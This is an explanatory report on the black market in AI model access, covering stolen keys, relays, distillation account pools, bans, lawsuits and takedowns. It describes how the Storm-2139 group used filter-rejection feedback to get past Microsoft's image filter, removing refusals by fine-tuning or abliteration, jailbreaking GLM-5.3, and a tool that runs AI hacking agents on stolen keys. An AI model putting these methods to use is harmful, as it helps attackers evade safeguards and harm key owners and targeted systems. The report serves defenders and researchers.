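A sign-up check can't stop a thief who takes over an honest customer's account, or a merchant who pays real people to pass the check. In both cases, somebody has to notice the misuse later and cut it off. By the break-even rule, each day of delay makes the account more profitable to a relay.

### How thieves take access and sell it

The cloud-security company Sysdig discovered stolen-key resale in May 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes how the trade worked by February 2025. Attackers broke into servers that ran vulnerable software and copied the keys they found there, or collected keys that programmers had left in public code. Scripts tested which models each key could use. Operators then loaded the working keys into a relay and sold access to it, so customers never saw the keys.

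One of these relays charged $30 a month and displayed its usage on a public page. In four and a half days, its customers sent 132,651 prompts and used about 2.2 billion tokens. The page valued this usage at $21,868, but it priced every token at the input rate, which is lower than the output rate. Sysdig used the average of the two rates and estimated the value at almost $50,000.

The lower figure is probably more accurate. Averaging the input and output prices is right only if customers used as much output as input, but the average request involved nearly 17,000 tokens, far more than a chatbot normally writes in one answer. Most of those tokens were probably earlier conversation that the customers' software resent with each new message.

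Even the lower figure works out at almost $4,800 a day for the victims. If the relay had 500 customers, it would have taken in only $500 a day. One victim may have paid most of the bill, because Claude models on Amazon's cloud accounted for 82% of the cost and the page listed a single Amazon key. (The operator may have used up other keys earlier.)

Thieves can also steal a session token, the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. Malware called an infostealer copies it from the victim's computer. When the thief loads the token into another browser, the website treats that browser as already logged in and doesn't require a password, second factor or passkey.

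Okta analysed a collection of infostealer data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. The number of tokens is a poor measure of how many AI accounts were stolen, because one Google or Microsoft login covers many services and some victims may never have used the AI ones.

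Some thieves sell access to AI models without stealing a key or token. According to Morin, the people behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar, the marketplace that took PayPal and cryptocurrency, automatically searched the internet for AI servers that accepted requests from anyone, tested what each server could do, and sold the access. The owner of such a server has no stolen key to revoke and has to start requiring a login. Some of the targets used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to files and databases. Morin warns that intruders could use these connections to reach a company's data, which might cost the company far more than the model use.

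Criminals now also use stolen keys to pay for attacks on other people. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an automated hacking tool on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. An AI agent then looks for weaknesses in those targets at the key owners' expense. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

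Pogorelec writes that this setup gets around the providers' safety training. But a stolen key leaves the model's refusals intact, so the tool would also need a jailbreak or requests that pass for lawful security testing.

### What key owners can do

GitHub and several security companies offer tools that scan code for keys that programmers have published by mistake. These tools can't find a key that an infostealer took from a laptop, but a provider can collect the thieves' data, as Okta did, and compare it with its own records. The provider doesn't need to log in with anyone's stolen details.

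Revoking a leaked key stops anyone from using it. The owner then has to find out how it leaked, or the replacement may leak the same way. Revoking one key may not be enough if the intruder controls the whole cloud account. Morin describes attackers who gained administrator rights within minutes, and others who tried to switch on models the victim had never used. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore still get a large AI bill, so it should block access to models in cloud accounts that don't need them.

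If a session token is stolen, the account owner has to end every open session, which changing the password may not do. Okta recommends watching for sessions whose circumstances suddenly change and then logging the user out everywhere, though it sells a product that does both.

**Short-lived credentials** expire before most thieves can sell them. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another 45 days on average. If its software instead requests a new credential every hour, a stolen one will last about 30 minutes on average. Short lifetimes don't help while malware is still on the machine, since the malware can copy each new credential.

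**Spending caps** limit the loss when other defenses fail. If all the Claude use in Sysdig's example was charged to one Amazon key, the key's owner was losing about $3,900 a day even at the lower valuation. A $500 cap would have stopped that in roughly three hours. But a thief who uses up the budget also shuts down the owner's product. Giving each program its own key and cap limits that damage to one program. An alert that only sends an email is much weaker, because the spending continues until someone reads it and acts, which may take longer at night or on a weekend.

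Owners can also restrict a key so that it works only from their own network addresses. This suits a company server better than an employee who travels. None of these measures is expensive, but the victims often didn't know that a key was exposed.

### Recognising a pool of accounts

Accounts in a large pool can look ordinary individually. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that the accounts generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Spread evenly, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. If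 Anthropic was banning accounts during that period, the remaining ones would have been busier, but a usage limit on each account would still have missed many of them.

A provider therefore has to look for what the accounts have in common. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, sorts the evidence into what people ask, who they say they are, where their requests come from and how they behave over time. Anthropic used all four kinds in the cases it published in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar traffic with coordinated timing. It also describes a prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst, which looked harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

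False alarms are a serious problem because most accounts are honest. Suppose that 10,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to pools, and that a test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The test would flag 9,000 pooled accounts and 9,900 honest ones. If the provider acted only on accounts that a second, unrelated test with the same error rates also flagged, it would act on 8,100 pooled accounts and 99 honest ones.

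In practice, though, the tests are usually related. Students on one course, for example, may share a university network, work to the same deadline and ask about the same assignment. A human reviewer should look at such a group before the provider closes its accounts.

A relay can also divide its traffic among a pool of accounts at Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, so that each company sees only part of it. Requests to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service go to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's cloud among the routes that Chinese companies allegedly used to reach Claude.

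CNAS proposes that the companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies that saw the same code would know they faced the same campaign without showing each other the prompts. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word of the prompt changes, so the companies would need a type that gives similar prompts similar codes. American companies are unsure whether competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customers' records, allow them to share this information. CNAS wants the government to clarify this.

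### What bans have achieved

In its February post, Anthropic named three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whose campaigns to copy its models had used about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic called the networks behind the campaigns "hydra clusters" because a new account replaced each one it banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

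Publicity and bans did not stop Moonshot, according to Anthropic's September threat report. In February, Anthropic had put Moonshot's total at 3.4 million exchanges. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg's coverage, puts Moonshot's total for May to July at more than 23 million.

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
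|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 5,380 | Over 23 million | About 4,300 |

If bans were getting faster, accounts should on average be producing less before they closed. The table suggests they are producing more, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic chooses which campaigns to disclose and the 5,380 accounts may not have produced all of Moonshot's exchanges. The figures also don't show what the copying would have cost without bans or how many smaller operators gave up.

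Relays plan for these losses. One large Chinese relay lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, as CNAS points out.

Bans also can't recover transcripts that have already been collected. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. If true, this is better evidence of a trade in transcripts than the unexplained datasets on Hugging Face, though it doesn't establish that the vendors got the transcripts from relays.

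### Closing accounts at once or mapping the pool first

A provider that finds one pooled account can ban it immediately or watch it to find the others. A relay might have 200 accounts that cost $5 each to replace. If the provider bans 20 a day, the relay spends $100 a day on replacements and its customers barely notice, because at least 180 accounts are always working. If the provider waits ten days and bans all 200 together, the relay spends the same $1,000 it would have spent over those ten days, but it also goes offline until it can restock. An order for 200 accounts at once may also exceed its supplier's stock.

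Waiting also gives the operator less information, because frequent small bans let them compare the accounts that survive with those that don't and work out which behaviour to change.

While a provider waits to ban accounts, the relay can keep using them. If the relay can replace banned accounts quickly, waiting allows little extra use, since the relay would have gone on serving its customers anyway. When replacements are slow, immediate bans shrink the pool of accounts, so a ten-day wait allows much more use than banning them at once. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and followed it from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's new model. It learned, for example, that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. But the campaign collected more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic hasn't said how many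 of them came after it noticed.

Every hour a provider spends watching a stolen key adds to the victim's bill, and the harm can be even greater if someone is using the key to attack other computers. The provider should revoke stolen keys at once and study the records it already has. It could slow down or cap the other accounts in a pool while it looks for more, although an alert operator may notice.

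### Mistaken bans and the owners of stolen accounts

Anthropic publishes every six months the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic (2025) gives the figures for late 2024, and a later update from Anthropic (2025) covers the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a blog post, repeats the figures for the second half of 2025. The latest figures come from an update of 23 July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

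| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose 25-fold. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban as it broadened its enforcement. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or users may have learned to write better appeals. The early figures are also not strictly comparable with the later ones, because Anthropic's 2025 pages describe enforcement of its usage policy, while the January 2026 page also mentions its terms and regional restrictions.

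Nine in ten appeals fail, but nobody knows how many of the people who appealed had broken the rules. The failure rate therefore doesn't support 凤凰网's inference that Anthropic would rather ban innocent users than miss guilty ones. Some bans do look careless. 袁 describes a user in China who lost an account he had kept for more than a year because Anthropic's system judged him to be under 18. He was breaking the regional rule anyway, but the system could presumably make the same mistake about an adult in Canada.

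The owner of a stolen account needs different treatment from a merchant with 500 fake ones. A ban harms the owner a second time by cutting off saved conversations and any software that depends on the account. The provider can instead revoke the keys, end all sessions and hold the account until the owner proves control of it. If one employee's key leaks, suspending that key is much less disruptive than suspending the company. According to the blog post, a ban can remove a whole organisation's access, and billing and appeals may not be coordinated with the ban.

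It is hard to tell an owner from a thief, because a thief with access to the victim's email can answer the provider's questions. A sudden change in use can help distinguish them. If an account was used to write marketing copy for two years and then began sending requests around the clock in several languages, it has probably changed hands.

### What a provider can check without knowing who is asking

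Some monitoring depends on seeing one person's requests together. A customer might ask how a company's login page works, then how to guess its staff's passwords, then how to hide the traces. Each question could come from a security tester, but the series may justify a closer look. A relay can send those three questions through three accounts and mix them with other people's homework questions, which leaves the provider without a clear history for anyone.

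Restrictions on countries and on dangerous capabilities have the same weakness, because they depend on who owns the account rather than who is using it. If a thief steals a login from a vetted security company, the provider may give the thief answers it would refuse to the public.

The relay can't hide the request itself, so the model's refusals still work, as do filters that check each prompt and answer. These defenses work best when one request contains the whole task. Coding agents often resend the earlier conversation with each new instruction, so a filter can check the earlier steps too, even if every request comes through a different account. The defenses are weakest when an attacker splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and starts a new conversation for each.

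The content of requests can sometimes reveal the user as well. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with China's military. The user asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic had no account for this user and seems to have inferred the military affiliation from the traffic.

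Such inferences depend on people revealing who they are. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, which a more careful operator could remove. When the access is stolen, the first name an investigator finds will be the victim's. Okta points out that this makes other crimes harder to trace to their real source. Investigators should treat the account holder as a possible victim and ask the provider for connection records before drawing conclusions.

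### Who bears the loss

The owner of a stolen key has the strongest reason to stop the theft, but may not learn of it until the bill arrives. The cloud company can see the use as it happens but has less reason to act, because it earns money from the use if the victim pays. It has more reason to act if it usually waives such bills. A rule that made cloud companies absorb most unauthorised charges would give them a reason to set low spending caps by default. Owners would still need to pay some of the charges, or they might stop protecting their keys.

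CNAS argues that developers have a strong incentive to stop competitors from copying their models, since they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from its use. Cloud companies care less about which developer is ahead, and the largest ones also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

The targets of the hacking tool that Bitsight found are in the worst position because they may have no contract with the AI provider or the stolen key's owner, and no way to revoke the key. Their protection depends on how quickly the provider or the owner acts, but the bill may be too small for either to notice.

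## Using lawsuits, seizures and arrests

A provider can close accounts, but only courts and police can seize a website or arrest someone. They can do so if the seller has broken a law they enforce and has people or property within their reach. Sellers of AI access differ widely on both points.

### Crime or broken contract

Someone in the United States who uses a stolen API key probably commits several federal crimes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and other laws cover wire fraud and trafficking in stolen access codes. Paying with a stolen card is a crime almost everywhere.

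By contrast, reselling access that somebody opened honestly and paid for is mainly a breach of contract. Microsoft's standard customer agreement, for example, forbids customers to rent, lend or sublicense its products. If a customer does so anyway, Microsoft can close the account or sue, but the police have little reason to get involved. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. A programmer who splits a Claude subscription with four friends therefore probably isn't violating the Act.

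Many relays fall between these cases because they lie when they sign up. Opening 500 accounts under invented names to collect free credits looks like ordinary fraud, since it obtains something valuable by deception. Even a relay that pays full price may risk a fraud charge. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person can commit wire fraud by lying to obtain a deal, even without intending to cost the other side money. It is unclear whether a prosecutor could use that ruling against a relay that lied about its customers' country.

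| Conduct | Likely position in US law | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a stolen key | Crime | Key owner, provider |
| Paying with a stolen card | Crime | Cardholder, card issuer, provider |
| Collecting free credits under false names | Probably fraud | Provider or cloud company |
| Selling a cheap model as Claude | Probably fraud against the buyer | Buyer, provider |
| Reselling or sharing an honestly opened account | Breach of contract | Provider |

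The law differs in other countries. Britain's Fraud Act makes a dishonest false statement a crime if the person making it intends to gain from it, even if nobody loses money.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, place duties on anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, but not on buyers. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A company that builds on a model already on file can usually go through a simpler registration, but a relay selling Claude can't because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

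A Chinese regulator could therefore act against a relay even if it had paid Anthropic for every token. An American prosecutor would have a much easier case if the relay ran on stolen keys. A defender should find out how a relay gets its accounts before deciding which country's authorities to approach.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action against sellers of AI access concerns stolen keys. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with DALL-E, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants gave their own customers a program for typing requests, and a relay forwarded each request to Microsoft with a stolen key. The program also reported when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped the defendants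 work out how to get past the filter. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft named the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members collected exposed keys from public sources. In its complaint, however, Microsoft alleged systematic theft but had not fully established how it was done. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

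Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which stopped the misuse it had found. According to the complaint, the group would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. The lawsuit came three months later, so its purpose was to stop the group from starting again with new keys.

Microsoft filed the suit on 19 December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It filed under seal, which kept the case secret while a judge considered an emergency order. The order let the company seize a website central to the operation. The court papers became public on 10 January 2025, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports.

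A court in Virginia could act against people in Asia and Europe because they relied on American companies. The group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are both based in Reston, Virginia. It also stored images on an Amazon server in the state. An American court could seize much less from a relay with a Chinese web address and host, although the relay would still need accounts with an American provider.

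Microsoft relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, racketeering law and several other claims, including one about trademarks. It did not sue for breach of contract because the people who had contracts with it were the victims. In the trademark claim, Microsoft argued that the group was spreading harmful images under Microsoft's name, since its system had labelled each picture with hidden data naming Microsoft as the source. A provider suing a relay that returns only text would need a different basis for a trademark claim, such as the relay's use of the name Claude in its advertising.

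Microsoft also claimed that the group had bypassed the technical locks on copyrighted software. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, and Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. That money would be hard to collect from a defendant in Iran.

Once the case was public, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one message described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the sender had an obvious motive to exaggerate someone else's role. Still, when a lawsuit leads sellers to inform on each other, the information can help investigators more than closing the website does.

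On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified a developer in Illinois but dropped its claims against them to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. The remaining defendants included three users who had broken into the service but apparently made nothing that violated Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the US and abroad.

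All of this is still only alleged. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, says the action cut off the group's revenue but reports no arrest or judgment. It reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have included any in this one.

Microsoft has not published sales or traffic figures from before and after the seizure. Its evidence of success is mostly the panic in the chat channels, which shows that members were frightened but not that they stopped for long. The wider trade continued. In February 2025, the month after the case became public, Sysdig described relays still selling access through stolen keys.

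### Suits and arrests in comparable cases

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly sued a Chinese relay operator, and no prosecutor appears to have charged one. The closest precedents involve people who sold other things they obtained through fake accounts.

Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft seized its websites in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York later issued a default judgment and permanent injunction against Duong Dinh Tu and two others, who never contested the case. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% as a result. This suggests that acting against account sellers can help, but Microsoft also improved its detection at the same time, which may explain part of the fall, and it doesn't say how long the fall lasted.

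A case from May 2026 even more closely resembles how relays obtain accounts. The sellers used more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get Microsoft certificates, which make software look trustworthy, and charged people spreading malware to use them. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes how the sellers got past identity checks with shell companies and forged government IDs, then advertised through Telegram. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the sellers continued. Partly because revocation had failed, the judge let Microsoft seize the sellers' web address and have their rented servers preserved as evidence.

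Because these sellers had opened the accounts themselves, Microsoft could also sue them for breach of contract. An AI provider could bring a similar case against an account merchant, and the provider's record of past bans would help show that bans alone were not enough.

Arrests depend heavily on where the sellers live. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 web addresses from Fake ONNX, a seller of phishing kits. An Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. In the similar RaccoonO365 case, arrests followed in Nigeria about three months after the seizure. Of the four people Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case, only the one in Britain lives somewhere that routinely extradites people to the US.

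Police can also target the malware that supplies stolen logins. In June 2026, investigators from several countries took down 326 servers and 142 web addresses used by StealC, an infostealer, and a related program called Amadey. But the collection of infostealer data that Okta analysed appeared on Telegram less than two months later. Although some of that data may have been old, criminals still had working logins to trade.

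### How long takedowns last

No one has measured how quickly buyers of AI access return after a seizure. The best substitute is research on booters, the attack-for-hire services whose PayPal accounts researchers helped to close. Like relays, booters sell cheap subscriptions online, have many customers with little technical skill, and can open a new site in a day.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied five years of attacks they had recorded with decoy servers that attackers tried to exploit. They compared the number of attacks after each police action with the number expected from earlier trends. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, while broader action reduced them for longer.

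*Assessing the aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examined the largest campaign so far, which began in December 2022. The study combined millions of attack records with data on web traffic, visits to the seized sites, and discussions on forums and Telegram.

| Action | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closed its booter section, October 2016 | Fell | 13 weeks |
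| FBI-led seizures and arrests, December 2018 | Fell by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| First wave of seizures, December 2022 | Fell by 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| Second wave, May 2023 | Little or no effect | None clearly measured |

These gains are useful but small. If attacks fell by 20 to 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, one such operation a year would prevent about 2 to 5% of the year's attacks. The 2018 operation would have prevented at least 6%. Repeating the operation more often might help, but the second wave was weak, so multiplying the first result by the number of operations would probably overstate the benefit.

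Roughly half of the booters seized in the first wave and all of those seized in the second returned under new web addresses, typically within a day, but their traffic was 80 to 90% lower than before. Vu and colleagues also found that users became more worried about their safety and some operators left the business. Attacks recovered anyway, so customers must have found other sellers or attacked by other means.

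Two of the researchers' posts on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper suggest a more modest way to judge success. *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, written 12 days after the first seizures, reports early signs that publicity had reduced both supply and demand. *Taking Down Booters* argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be worthwhile, even if the market survived. By that standard, a fall in new customers may matter more than a fall in total sales.

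Police have tried to reach those new customers directly. Alongside the seizure of nine booter sites, American agencies and Dutch police bought search adverts warning people who looked for attack services that such services are illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A similar warning could put off Westerners who don't realise that a cheap chatbot runs on a stolen key. It would be less persuasive to a student in Beijing, who is unlikely to fear American police.

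Research on drug markets supports the same conclusion. In November 2014, an international police operation called Onymous closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other drug markets on the dark web. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that buyers and sellers moved to the surviving markets, the trade recovered within a couple of months, and prices did not rise.

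In 2017, Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for about a month. During that time, American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay, and many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa. The police collected delivery addresses for thousands of buyers before shutting Hansa down. Taking over a relay would give police even more information, because a relay's operator can see everything customers type. But it would also expose the private work of many people who had committed no crime, so a covert takeover would be hard to justify unless the service mainly served criminals.

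Seizing a relay's web address would probably cause less lasting damage than seizing a booter's. Customers' software would stop working at once, because it sends requests to that address. But the operator can post a new address in a chat group within minutes, and customers with money left in their accounts have a strong reason to look for it. The seizure would do more damage if police also took the server that holds customers' balances, or if the provider closed the account pool on the same day.

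### Requests to hosts and platforms

The owner of Hack Forums, not the police, closed its booter section after a series of very large attacks brought unwelcome attention. The effect lasted longer than that of any single police action in the table. WormGPT first went on sale on the same forum. A marketplace's owner can close the place where beginners find sellers, whereas seizing a website removes only one seller.

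Requests to infrastructure companies have had mixed results. Okta investigated Poison Claude, the relay that ran on free credits, and reported its findings to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for websites and hides where their servers are. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the relay's main site, but as of 16 July 2026 it had declined to act on a second web address, which the service used to handle customers' requests.

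The warning may have deterred new customers. Existing customers' software used the second address and would never have displayed the warning, so anyone with credit left could presumably continue. Okta doesn't give Cloudflare's reasons. One possible explanation is that phishing is a familiar abuse with an established response, while a site that resells Claude doesn't deceive visitors in the same way.

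Cloudflare did work with Microsoft to dismantle the infrastructure of the RaccoonO365 group, but Microsoft had a court order and evidence that the sellers were stealing passwords. Okta had neither a court order nor proof that the accounts behind Poison Claude were stolen. A defender with evidence like Okta's might do better by finding the company that actually hosts the relay. Okta was able to do this because the operators made a mistake that revealed part of the service was running on a rented server in Mumbai.

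The right complaint depends on the platform. GitHub should quickly remove a file that contains working stolen keys, but it has much less reason to remove general relay software. The best argument to Taobao, as to the Chinese wallet companies, is probably that the seller is offering an unregistered AI service. A complaint to Telegram should identify the seller's main channel as well as individual advertisements.

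Takedown requests require little effort, and a defender can make them while a court case is still months away. They also alert sellers, so an investigator who hopes to seize a server should save copies of the evidence and talk to the police before asking anyone to take the site down.

### Whether Washington can stop the resellers

Two articles in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, disagree sharply about what the US government could achieve. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that resellers are supplying China illegally and that Washington already has the tools to go after them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, July 2026) predicts that government action will have only a limited effect.

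On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who wasn't a US national. Anthropic disabled both models, and the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examines the legal basis of the order, which the government had not published.

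Uren accepts that this probably stopped Chinese companies from copying the two models, but only because it effectively stopped everybody from using them. Uren thinks any weaker restriction leaves suppliers enough profit to find a way around it. Deterring a few large laboratories would also leave most customers in the market.

The government could also act against specific companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts American exports to the companies on it. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and is subject to American regulators. Uren considers this approach more promising but doubts that the government will risk its relationship with Beijing. He cites Reuters reporting that in June officials had prepared to add more than 100 Chinese companies to the list but held back.

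In April 2026, the White House had made even milder promises to share information about distillation, help companies coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department also complained formally to Beijing, and the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as slander. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expected these steps to help but not stop the copying, and argued for tighter controls on the chips that Chinese developers need.

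The two positions conflict less than their headlines suggest. American authorities can seize a .com address, order an American cloud company to preserve a server, or charge an operator who sells stolen keys. They can do all of this without eliminating the whole trade, which Uren thinks is out of reach. The harder problem for the Feldman article's position is finding the right people to target. Most of the relay operators in the CISPA audit were anonymous, and the government can't usefully put an unknown WeChat user on a trade blacklist.

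Account wholesalers are better targets. They handle more money and are more likely to have used stolen cards or forged documents, which gives prosecutors a criminal case. Some also have to send agents outside China to recruit people to pass identity checks. Italy arrested Xu Zewei, whom the US accuses of hacking for China, while he was on holiday in Milan, and extradited him in 2026. A wholesaler facing American charges would risk arrest and extradition on every recruiting trip.

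## Allowing for buyers who switch to open-weight models

When bans, seizures or payment closures make illicit access to Claude or ChatGPT expensive or unreliable, buyers can pay more, use another company's lawful service, give up, or switch to an open-weight model that no provider can take away. A defender who overlooks this last option will count every customer a relay loses as a success, including any who switched to a model that rarely refuses and that nobody monitors.

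### How a model loses its refusals

A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in its parameters, so anyone who has the parameters can remove it. One method is to train the model a little further, either on harmful answers or on ordinary conversations with all the refusals deleted. Another, called abliteration, needs no further training. It uses software to suppress the one identifiable pattern in the model's internal activity that refusals have been found to depend on.

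In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent 55 harmful requests to modified and unmodified models. Further training raised the share of requests that the models answered from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from 13% to 68%.

Altering a large current model isn't expensive either. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises Anthropic research that put the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Many attackers could manage without altering the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. However, CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, would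 help build exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

People can use an altered model through a website, run it on a rented server, or download it and run it at home, where no company can cut off their access.

### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models by mid-2024, too many to test individually. Lin and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *Malla*, instead collected 17,104 likely candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They mapped which models were derived from which others and which datasets each was trained on. They then trained a program on 2,436 labelled models to classify the rest. It could flag a model with almost no description if the model's parent was uncensored or its training data was harmful.

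The program labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, and all 84 that the researchers sampled were. However, about 75% were compressed copies of other models, made to run on smaller computers, which leaves roughly 2,950 others. Only 413 models' descriptions mentioned offensive hacking, compared with 3,446 that mentioned erotic or similar role-play.

The download figures are weak evidence of crime. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular accounted for nearly half. Most of those ten were general-purpose models, such as Mistral-7B, that developers use for ordinary projects. These models count as uncensored because they lack effective safeguards, even if nobody removed any.

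The researchers also looked for products built on these models. Of 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services, they confirmed that 52 used an uncensored open-weight model. Thirty-seven of these offered erotic role-play, and ten offered hacking help or malicious code. The true number of applications using such models is probably higher, since the researchers could identify the models behind only 65. They found another 229 projects on GitHub, most of them harmless tools for running a chatbot at home.

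The evidence from criminal forums is thin. Lin and colleagues searched Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums for the models' names and found 16,106 listings, but after filtering and checking by hand, only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative to services such as WormGPT. Some criminals have therefore already switched and are teaching others, but 32 listings can't show how many. The search also didn't cover private chats and Telegram channels, where much of this advice may now circulate.

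### The case that suppression is pointless

If criminals can switch to a free open-weight model, closing relays may only inconvenience honest customers and push criminals to systems nobody can monitor. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run open models are the greater danger. He expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in, with no provider to notice.

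Recent tests support part of this argument. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which five months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded 56 times, and chance could explain the difference. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

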